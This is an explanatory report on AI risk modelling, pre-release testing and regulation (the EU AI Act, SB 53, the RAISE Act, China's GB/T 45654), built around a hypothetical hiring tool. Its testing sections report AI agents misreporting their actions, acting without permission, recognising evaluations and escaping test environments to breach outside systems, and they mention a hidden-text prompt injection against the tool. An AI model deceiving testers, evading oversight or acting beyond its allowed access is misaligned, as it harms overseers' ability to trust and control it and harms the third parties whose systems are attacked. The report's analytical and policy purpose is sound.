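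**System-theoretic process analysis** (STPA) is a method for finding harm that can arise even when no component breaks. It describes a system as a set of control loops, in which a controller acts on something and receives feedback. In the hiring case, the recruiter is a controller because she can overrule the tool. If she reads only the top of the list, she learns nothing about the good applicants at the bottom and may conclude that the tool works well. This can happen even when the software works as designed and she reads as much as her workload allows. Mixing a random sample of low-ranked applications into her reading is a safeguard that takes little effort. STPA is probably the best of these methods for any tool that shares decisions with people, although it doesn't produce probabilities.

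*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends using **structured expert estimates** to provide numbers where data are missing. In a common procedure, each expert privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again. This curbs overconfidence, but it takes weeks of skilled people's time and doesn't correct mistakes the experts share.

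Jackson and colleagues warn that the classical methods assume analysts can specify most failures in advance. That assumption fails for a chatbot that will discuss anything, but it is much closer to true for the hiring tool, which does one job and produces one kind of output.

### The hiring case in numbers

An event tree for career gaps needs only four numbers. All of them are invented, like the case itself.

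| Step | Share of the previous line | Applications a year |
|---|---|---|
| The employer receives applications | | 10,000 |
| The application shows a career gap | 12% | 1,200 |
| The tool wrongly rejects it because of the gap | 5% | 60 |
| Reviewers miss the error | 70% | 42 |

The calculation is 10,000 × 0.12 × 0.05 × 0.70 = 42 wrongful rejections a year. Doubling any one of the percentages doubles the result, but the firm and the employer know some of them better than others. The employer can count career gaps in last year's applications, and a small trial would show roughly how many errors reviewers miss. The tool's error rate is much harder to estimate before testing.

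| Input | Plausible range | Wrongful rejections a year |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with a career gap | 11% to 13% | 39 to 46 |
| Errors by the tool | 2% to 10% | 17 to 84 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 60% to 80% | 36 to 48 |

The error rate has the largest effect on the number of wrongful rejections, so the firm should spend its testing budget there first. Reducing it is also the best safeguard. If a design change cuts the error rate from 5% to 1%, wrongful rejections fall to about 8. Halving the share of errors that reviewers miss would leave 21 and cost much more, because someone would have to reread thousands of justified rejections to find the 60 errors. Both changes together would leave about 4. Article 9 also puts design ahead of human checks.

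The single figure of 42 leaves out several things, including the lopsided range for the error rate, in which 10% is further from the best guess of 5% than 2% is. A standard formula for averaging such estimates adds the lowest value, four times the best guess and the highest value, then divides by six. That gives (2 + 20 + 10) / 6, or 5.3%, and about 45 rejections.

The 70% also needs care because it must be the share of errors that reviewers miss when the tool has already rejected the application. Recruiters who are good at judging applications in general may still miss these errors, because they trust the ranking or never open the rejected files. If they open none of those files, all 60 errors will go uncorrected.

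The count also varies by chance. Even if every input is exactly right, it will fall between about 29 and 55 in 19 years out of 20, so an employer that finds 35 wrongful rejections one year and 50 the next can't conclude that the tool has got worse.

The next step is to estimate severity. A wrongly rejected applicant loses an interview, and if one interview in ten leads to a job, 42 wrongful rejections mean that about four people miss out on a job. Recruiters working without the tool also hold career gaps against people. If they wrongly rejected 60 applicants a year for this reason, the tool would be an improvement. Article 9 does not mention such a comparison, but a firm that leaves it out can hardly explain why its residual risk is acceptable.

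### Duties for the most capable models

The rules for the most capable models concern disasters, so they do not cover wrongful rejections. The hiring firm has no duties under these rules, though the company that published the open model might.

In the EU, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had to assess and reduce that risk since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A code of practice from July 2025 offers a voluntary way to comply. A developer that signs it undertakes to:

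1. identify the systemic risks, always including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation;
2. write scenarios for how each could happen;
3. gather evidence, test the model, and then model and estimate each risk;
4. compare the result with criteria for acceptable risk that it set beforehand;
5. proceed only if the risk is acceptable, and otherwise add safeguards and reassess.

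The code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, does not define the term, and specialists have not agreed on a definition. Two signatories could therefore produce very different risk models for similar systems and both claim to comply.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using the models internally. The duty to send summaries covers unreleased models, which rules that apply only at the point of sale would miss.

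New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the final version takes its wording on the published framework from California. Registration opened in November 2026, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general has set up an enforcement team. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

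The threshold for a catastrophe is high. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes New York's definition, which matches California's in substance. New York's definition covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model also gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

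Neither state sets a maximum level of risk. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Californian approach as trusting companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims. A company with a lax framework could follow it and stay within the law. *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, called SB 53 a step forward but wanted stronger minimum risk thresholds and robust outside evaluations. Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz feared instead that the law would squeeze out start-ups. Thomas Woodside, whose organisation co-sponsored the law, replied that training a model covered by it costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which a tiny start-up cannot spend. Woodside's reply is convincing,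 and Brundage's objection is more serious than McCune's.

### An attempt to put numbers on cyberattacks

Most developers of frontier models test their models' capabilities and add safeguards if a model passes a dangerous threshold. This approach does not show how much harm to expect or how much the safeguards reduce it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the harm itself in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

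They built nine scenarios, from simple phishing to state espionage, and calculated the expected yearly loss in each as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack.

To estimate an attack's chance of success, the researchers divided it into steps, such as gaining entry and moving through the network, and multiplied the probabilities of success at each step. They used past data and expert review to set a baseline for a world in which AI gave attackers negligible help. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill.

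Because the four factors are multiplied together, the expected loss roughly doubles if AI raises each of them by just 20% (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). Errors in the estimates compound in the same way.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. That scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert in each of two rounds, with a facilitated discussion between the rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

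In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in October 2025 raised the expected loss above the baseline. The losses rose further for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in the two tests. No single factor explained the increase across scenarios, so AI seemed to help attackers carry out both more and better attacks. In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated loss fell. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found that the language model had used narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the average, so at least part of the fall came from the method.

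The uncertainty is very large. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human experts' figure for the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. The human experts also disagreed with one another, most about quantities at high levels of AI capability. One expert's estimate for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

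Some assumptions push the results up, because the model assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities and that defences do not improve. Others may push them down, since the nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime and cannot include kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. The figures for "current" AI are also more than a year old, and Singer and colleagues report that models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

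The study's structure is still useful because it shows where an estimate comes from and lets a critic replace one number without discarding the rest. But the study is far too weak a basis for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release.

### The dispute over "foreseeable"

All these duties depend on what a developer ought to have foreseen. In September 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act, Microsoft's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) asked lawmakers to narrow the duty for developers of foundation models, which the Act now calls general-purpose models. Parliament's text required developers to reduce "reasonably foreseeable" risks, and Microsoft wanted to limit this to "identified" risks. It argued that most risks depend on the context and the particular use, which often only the company deploying the model can predict.

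This argument has some merit. The company that published the open model in the hiring case could not have known that a small firm would use it to rank applications, or what that firm would add to its training data. If the law required the company to foresee every such product, the company would have to write thousands of risk models about customers it had never met.

A duty to address only identified risks rewards developers for not looking for them. A company that runs no tests has nothing to fix, while a careful competitor has to fix every problem it finds. Extending the duty to "reasonably foreseeable" risks removes this advantage, because a company is then judged against what a careful developer would have found. The developer also knows things that its customers cannot easily discover, such as what went into the training data and which tests the model failed.

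Separating kinds of use from individual uses removes much of the disagreement. The publisher of the open model could not foresee this particular hiring tool, but it could easily foresee that somebody would use the model to sort CVs, and it could check whether the model treats career gaps unfairly. The hiring firm can foresee much more, and the employer more still. Microsoft's paper came close to this position elsewhere, in its proposed recital on sharing information with customers, which referred to steps against "known and reasonably foreseeable risks" that the supplier could reasonably mitigate.

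The final Act ended up near that compromise. Article 9 keeps "reasonably foreseeable" for high-risk systems but excludes risks that the developer cannot reasonably reduce. Among developers of general-purpose models, only those with the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* explains the result as a combination of precaution, which makes developers anticipate misuse, and proportionality, which limits what they must do about it. New York moved in the same direction. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, an earlier version of the RAISE Act counted harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, but the final law adopted the broader "foreseeable and material risk".

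Companies also worry about hindsight, since almost any accident looks foreseeable afterwards. A dated risk model is a good defence against this. If the hiring firm can show that it considered career gaps before release, estimated the error rate and explained its choice of safeguard, a court can judge the decision by what the firm knew at the time. The same risk model will count against the firm if it shows that the firm found the problem and ignored it.

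Others agree that developers should look ahead but distrust the numbers. "42 wrongful rejections" sounds like a measurement, but it depends on a guessed figure of 5%. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantification, warn that people give figures too much weight, especially precise-looking ones. Jackson and colleagues add that most current models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be linked, and analysts seldom have data on any of them.

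Defenders of numerical estimates reply that verbal ratings rest on the same guesses, which are just harder to see. Two managers can agree that a risk is "low" while one has ten rejections in mind and the other 500. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing figures lets experts find where they disagree. Ranges and broad bands of risk both reduce the false precision, and some researchers now prefer broad bands for AI. Drawing the causal steps can also reveal a missing safeguard before anyone makes any estimates.

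The objection is much stronger for catastrophes than for hiring. The firm can check its 5% against a few hundred real applications and correct it within weeks. Nobody can check the probability of a rare attack this way, and a wrong estimate may go uncorrected until the attack happens. Touzet and colleagues found that the five safety-critical sectors they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, all combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for unacceptable outcomes. For frontier models, too, the estimates are better suited to comparing safeguards than to deciding how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. Guarantees against the worst outcomes would require AI systems whose behaviour engineers can verify, and Touzet and colleagues concede that today's models are too opaque for that.

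## Testing before release

The risk model for the hiring tool rested mainly on a guess that the tool wrongly rejects 5% of applicants with career gaps. To replace this guess with a measurement, the firm tests the tool on applications for which it already knows the right answer and counts the mistakes. It first has to decide what counts as a mistake and how many it will accept, which is harder than the counting. Most laws leave both decisions to the developer.

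### What the laws require

Under Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system may test at any suitable point during development but must test before release. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A probabilistic threshold limits how often a system may fail. For a hiring tool, the threshold might be 95% confidence that it wrongly rejects fewer than 1% of qualified applicants with career gaps. Setting the threshold before testing stops the developer from looking at the results and then choosing a standard that the tool meets.

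The thresholds must suit the system's intended purpose. Testing must also show that the system meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, which include reducing the risk from foreseeable misuse, so it would be risky for a developer to skip tests for misuse.

The European Commission's *Article 15* names three qualities that a high-risk system must have to an "appropriate" level:

- **Accuracy** is how often the output is right. The developer must declare the level, and the metric behind it, in the instructions for use.
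- **Robustness** means that the system copes with errors and odd inputs, such as a crookedly scanned CV or dates in an unfamiliar format.
- **Cybersecurity** means that it resists deliberate attack. An applicant might hide white text on a white page telling the model to rank the application first.

The article also covers systems that keep learning after sale. If the tool learned from the choices of recruiters who read only the top of its list, those choices would appear to confirm its earlier rankings even though the rankings had shaped them. The developer must remove such feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible.

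Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds and does not define "appropriate". It requires the Commission to "encourage" the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and the parallel ones for general-purpose models. The firm has until 2 December 2027 to comply, and may have technical standards to follow by then.

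Under the Russian draft of March 2026, operators would instead have had to test whether anyone could use the system to break Russian law, but this duty did not survive into law. To comply, the employer in the hiring case would have had to list unlawful uses, such as screening out women of childbearing age or extracting health details from CVs, and then try to make the tool perform each one. Even if every attempt had failed, this would not have proved that no unlawful use was possible. Almost any general-purpose model has some unlawful use, so an operator that searched honestly would have found one. The operator's duties in BGP Litigation's briefing include no pass mark, so the operator would not have known whether it could still go ahead.

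### China's pass marks

China's standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets numerical criteria for testing. The State Administration for Market Regulation and a sister agency published it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), and it took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, mainly those that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so it does not bind companies by itself. But it supports the filing that such services must complete with the authorities, which gives providers a strong reason to follow it. The hiring tool falls outside the standard because it ranks applications for an employer and does not generate content for the public.

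The standard lists 31 risks, including inciting the overthrow of the socialist system, gender discrimination, breaches of privacy and unhelpful medical information. Providers build three question banks, update them at least monthly, and draw random samples from them.

| What the provider tests | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 that people check and 1,000 that software checks | At least 90% of answers |
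| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Whether it answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The 90% mark is in the main requirements, and the other two are in an appendix of reference methods. The last row is a good addition because a model that refused everything would do very well on the first two tests and be useless. The questions the model must answer cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as gender, age and health, so a provider cannot pass by making the model refuse every question on sensitive subjects.

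A pass mark of 90% is stricter than it looks, because the provider measures the model's raw output, before any filter removes bad answers. The questions also target the risks, so the failure rate in ordinary conversation should be much lower than 10%.

Averaging is a more serious weakness because it can hide failures on a whole topic. The bank needs only 50 questions on gender discrimination, so if it holds 2,000 in all, a model could fail all 50 and lose only 2.5 percentage points. Each provider also builds its own bank, so a model that scores 93% at one company may be less safe than one that scores 91% at another. Chance matters too when a score is near the pass mark. A model that gives 900 safe answers out of 1,000 has a true rate of between about 88% and 92% on questions like these.

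Providers must assess the model again after important updates. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, says in its introduction that the stricter measures may be hard to enforce because competition in China's AI industry is fierce and new models appear in quick succession.

The Chinese standard makes it far easier than the EU Act does for a small company to tell whether it has tested enough, but its one set of numbers has to suit every service. A 90% threshold would be unacceptable for software that controls a lift's brakes, so the EU Act, which covers both lifts and hiring, could hardly have set a single figure.

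### Running the test

Neither text gives a full procedure for a tool like the firm's. A sound one has seven steps:

1. **Define the failure.** "A bad ranking" is too vague to count. The firm could record a failure whenever the tool puts an applicant below the interview line although two experienced recruiters, who have not seen the score, would both invite that person.
2. **Set the threshold.** The event tree helps here. The firm might decide that it can defend the eight wrongful rejections a year that go with an error rate of 1%.
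3. **Draw a sample that resembles real use.** The employer's applications from last year are a good source if the firm has not trained the tool on them. Only about 12% show a career gap, so a random 1,000 would contain roughly 120. The firm should draw extra applications from this group and report its results separately.
4. **Add adversarial tests.** Here testers try to make the tool fail, for example with hidden text or a CV that repeats every word of the job advertisement.
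5. **Record the results.** The record should include the exact version of the tool, every input and output, and any test that the firm started and abandoned.
6. **Decide on release.** If the tool misses the threshold, the firm can repair it, narrow its purpose or drop it. Someone other than the sales manager should make this decision.
7. **Test again after changes.** Earlier results belong to the version that the firm tested.

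The firm should keep the adversarial results separate from the others. Testers choose attacks they expect to work, so a count of 20 successes in 100 attacks does not measure how often the tool fails on ordinary applications. It does show what a determined applicant could achieve, and many applicants could use a single reliable trick if it spread on social media.

A silent trial makes the sample in step 3 more realistic. The tool scores new applications for a month while recruiters work as usual without seeing the scores, and the firm then compares the scores with the recruiters' decisions. Article 9 allows testing in real-world conditions, but a separate article requires safeguards, including a plan that a regulator approves and, as a rule, the informed consent of the people involved.

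### What a clean result proves

Suppose the firm runs 300 tests and finds no failures. A tool that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 about one time in 20, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. At 95% confidence, the firm can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1%. An employer that receives 10,000 applications a year could still see 100 errors.

A system with failure rate *p* has a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of passing *n* tests in a row. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives a value very close to 3/*n* when the failure rate is small, which statisticians call the rule of three.

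| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence | Errors in 10,000 applications |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

These are upper limits. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show it.

Showing that a failure is ten times rarer takes ten times as many tests. If two recruiters spend five minutes each on every application, 3,000 tests take 500 hours of their time. A large software company can spare those hours, but a small one would struggle to. To show that a disaster happens less than once in a million uses, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure, so repeating tests cannot show that a frontier model will never cause a catastrophe.

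A single failure also increases the number of tests required. To show a failure rate below 1%, the firm needs 299 tests if none fails, 473 if one does and 628 if two do. It must choose one of these plans before testing, because a firm that keeps adding tests until the results look good will eventually pass by chance.

Small tests can also reject good products. A tool with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% threshold, would get through 300 tests without a failure only 22% of the time. If the firm instead runs 3,000 tests and allows up to 20 failures, it has at least as much protection against a bad tool, and the good one passes about nine times in ten.

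The same reasoning improves the estimate in the risk model. If the tool wrongly rejects 15 of 300 qualified applicants with career gaps, the measured rate is 5%, and the true rate is probably between 3% and 8%. At those rates, about 25 to 67 wrongful rejections a year would remain after review. The firm's original guess was 17 to 84. The new range is only modestly narrower, but it is based on evidence, and running four times as many tests would halve its width.

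### Why the sample matters more than its size

All these figures assume that the test applications are a random sample of those the tool will process. Suppose a fifth of the employer's applicants have foreign qualifications, the test set includes none of them, and the tool fails on 10% of their applications. The tool will then make at least 200 errors a year (10,000 × 0.20 × 0.10), although 3,000 tests without an error seemed to show that it would make no more than 10. Another 3,000 tests of the same kind would miss these errors too, and would make the employer more confident in the low estimate.

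The tests must also be independent. A firm with too few CVs might take 30 and have a language model reword each one ten times. If the tool handles all versions of a CV alike, the firm has effectively run only 30 tests, and a clean result rules out only failure rates above about 10%. A developer who repairs the tool after every failure and repeats the same 300 tests has a similar problem. The tool eventually passes because the developer has fitted it to those applications, and only a fresh sample can show whether it has improved.

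### How tests mislead

Developers often test language models on public benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. The internet text used to train the models may include these benchmarks. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote about 1,200 new problems in the style of a popular arithmetic benchmark. Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, and several families of models did worse at almost every model size. The leading models of the time lost very little accuracy, so having seen the benchmark in training did not explain all their success.

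In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) tested models for memorisation more directly. They gave models the description of a software bug, without the code, and asked which file contained it. The best accuracy was 76% for bugs from a well-known benchmark and 53% for bugs from software outside it. A model that names the right file without seeing any files may well be remembering the answer. The hiring firm can't inspect what the open model learned from, so it should test with recent, unpublished applications rather than public collections of sample CVs.

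A system's results in a fair test can still be a poor guide to how well it works in use. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) evaluated a widely used program that warns American hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer had reported that the program scored a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not 76% to 83% of the time. At the hospital in the study, it did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

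People may do poorly with a model that does well on its own. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave medical scenarios to language models and to 1,298 members of the public. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people who consulted them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group without the models. Users left out symptoms or overlooked a correct suggestion. Today's models may draw out more information, but some tests of the hiring tool should still include recruiters, because a test of the ranking alone cannot show what happens when a tired recruiter uses it.

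A newer problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to do this in emissions tests, but a language model can pick up the ability from its training without anyone intending it. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and the human comparison group 0.92. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave better in it, but if it does, the results overstate its safety, and a larger sample does not correct the error. Testers can use material from real conversations and check behaviour again after release.

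This last problem matters much less for a ranking tool than for an agent, a system that uses software and websites to carry out tasks by itself. Both of the main testing controversies of 2026 centred on agents.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help. But it was less consistently honest than its predecessor with users about what it had or had not done, and more prone to continue without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even where this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports OpenAI's public confirmation.

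Nobody knows what rate of dishonesty is acceptable in an AI agent, but a company can require a new model to be no more dishonest than its predecessor. This threshold is practical, although the predecessor may itself have been too dishonest. Dishonesty also complicates testing, because testers cannot rely on the model's account of its actions and have to check the logs.

The case shows that internal tests can stop the release of a valuable product, but it is weaker evidence that they usually will. Zeff calls it a rare case, and OpenAI both set the standard and judged the result. The decision was also easier for OpenAI than it would be for a company with nothing else to sell, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

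### Harm during the tests

In 2026, several AI agents caused harm during testing, although laws on pre-release testing rest on the assumption that the danger begins when a product leaves the laboratory. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Google disclosed another case in September. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), a Gemini model in a cybersecurity test found information online, guessed passwords and entered the systems of three real companies, which it treated as part of the exercise.

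The EU Act may not cover such incidents, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system is "placed on the market or put into service". Recital 25 says the Act should not undermine research. Without some exemption, developers would have to comply with the rules before they could run the tests that show whether they comply.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the exemption clearly applies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, quotes him as calling it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into service. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. It also told Soares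 that the duties for the most advanced models apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, reads the exemption as covering only the time before any deployment, even inside the company. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, cites OpenAI's technical report, which found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach. If OpenAI's staff were already using that model for their daily work, it was arguably past the testing stage. But the Act defines putting into service for a company's own use as use "in the Union", and a laboratory in California could dispute that its use qualifies.

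The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that exception fits poorly here. In the Act, the term refers to planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, and neither company planned to test on outsiders' systems.

Scannell has the better argument on the wording alone for a model that a company was only testing, but the Commission's reading would produce a more sensible result. The owner of a hacked system suffers the same damage whether or not the model was on sale, and a wide exemption rewards companies for classifying risky work as research. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports a possible compromise, based on people familiar with the inquiry, in which the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Companies would also find it harder to invoke the exemption for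 any model that was already on the market when they tested it.

The Commission has not yet committed to a formal case. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the Commission's AI Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests to developers of advanced models cover security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson said that the Commission had sent only requests and was still assessing the replies. The maximum fine is 3% of annual sales.

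Even if the exemption applies, testing is still subject to other laws. Article 2 requires testers to follow other EU legislation, and a non-profit organisation has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, a case that OpenAI calls meritless. The exemption is easier to apply to the hiring firm, which may test its tool on old applications in its own office without meeting the high-risk duties, though data protection law still applies. Once the firm tries the tool on current applicants, it is testing in the real world and loses the exemption.

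Developers of agents face a harder choice about whether to allow internet access during tests. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators could restrict models' internet access until companies fix the safety problems. Cutting the connection would have protected Hugging Face, but it also makes a test less like real use, and a capable model may more easily recognise that it is being tested. Developers can build copies of real websites inside a closed network, with invented users and passwords that don't work outside it. This takes time and money, and somebody still has to check that the network is closed.

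## Defining and measuring discrimination

To test its tool for discrimination, the hiring firm has to compare groups of applicants to see which ones the tool's mistakes affect, rather than just count the mistakes as it would in a test for accuracy. It first needs to know which differences between people the law forbids the tool to act on.

### Sorting people by behaviour

The Russian draft's duty to exclude discriminatory features, which parliament left out of the law it passed, covered discrimination "by behaviour or personal characteristics", in the words of BGP Litigation's briefing. Similar words appear in a ban that has applied in the EU since February 2025. Article 5 of the AI Act forbids social scoring, in which an AI system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The EU ban has conditions, however. It applies only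 if the score leads to at least one of two results:

- worse treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from;
- worse treatment that is unjustified, or disproportionate to the behaviour or its gravity.

The conditions matter because ordinary businesses routinely treat some customers worse for their behaviour. A bank charges more to a borrower who has missed payments, and a card company blocks a card used in two distant countries within an hour. Few people would want to forbid either practice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that credit scoring, insurance scoring and fraud detection stay outside the ban if they have a legitimate purpose, relevant data and proportionate safeguards. The Russian wording had no such conditions, so taken literally it covered the bank's scoring model as well as a system that punishes people for their political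 posts.

A Russian court might have supplied the missing conditions, since "discrimination" usually implies an unjustified difference, but the developer would have had to decide which features to remove long before any judge ruled. For the hiring tool, a judge could have borrowed the test in Article 3 of Russia's Labour Code, which is in force. It forbids distinctions unrelated to a worker's professional qualities and permits those that the job requires. That test would not fit a model used to price insurance or choose tenants.

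Under the EU ban on social scoring, the same kind of score can be lawful or forbidden depending on the data used. Mondaq's *Boundaries of AI* lists examples from the European Commission's non-binding guidelines. A lender may score borrowers on relevant financial data such as income and expenses, but a welfare agency may not use unrelated data to estimate which recipients of household allowances are committing fraud. In the example closest to hiring, a public labour agency that scores unemployed people to decide who gets help finding work breaks the ban if it includes unrelated data such as marital status, chronic illness or past addiction. The ban also applies to private companies. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025), software that recommends insurance premiums or assesses creditworthiness could amount to social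 scoring if it relies on unrelated personal characteristics.

The ban on social scoring should not normally cover the hiring tool, because work history is clearly relevant to a job application. The tool would come much closer to the ban if the firm added applicants' late rent payments or their arguments on social media. Even if the ban does not cover it, the tool can still discriminate unlawfully, for example through its penalty for career gaps.

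### Unequal treatment and unequal effect

The AI Act does not define discrimination. From December 2027, Article 10 will require developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, and it refers to discrimination that EU law already prohibits. Developers therefore have to look at older equality laws, which already bind employers whether or not they use AI. In employment, these laws prohibit discrimination based on sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation.

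These laws cover two forms of discrimination. **Unequal treatment** means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, as when the tool scores the same CV lower under a woman's name. EU lawyers call this direct discrimination, whether or not the employer intended it. **Unequal effect** means that a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. EU lawyers call this indirect discrimination and Americans call it disparate impact. The employer can defend such a rule by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

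The classic American case is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two tests for its better jobs, which excluded far more Black workers than white ones. The Supreme Court ruled against the company, which had never shown that either requirement predicted how well people did the work.

Equality law does not protect conduct in itself, and a career gap is conduct. But women take more parental leave than men, and people with serious illnesses also spend time out of work, so a tool that marks down applicants for gaps will probably hurt women and disabled people more than others. The employer then has to justify the criterion. An airline could easily justify preferring pilots who have flown recently, but a company hiring a payroll clerk would struggle to justify marking down an applicant for two years at home. This approach is more workable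 than the Russian draft's unqualified reference to behaviour, because it lets employers consider conduct relevant to the job.

Whether unequal effects should count as discrimination is politically contested in the United States. An April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects. The order did not change Title VII, the federal law on discrimination at work, so workers can still bring such cases themselves.

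Each form of discrimination needs its own test. To look for unequal treatment, the firm can change only the trait and check whether the outcome changes. It might test 500 CVs, each first with a man's name and then with a woman's. Suppose the tool selects only the man in 20 pairs and only the woman in 5. If the tool favoured neither sex, a split at least that uneven across those 25 pairs would occur only about four times in 1,000, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

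This test would not reveal the penalty for career gaps, because both versions of a CV contain the same gap. To find unequal effects, the firm has to compare outcomes across real groups of applicants.

### Counting who gets through

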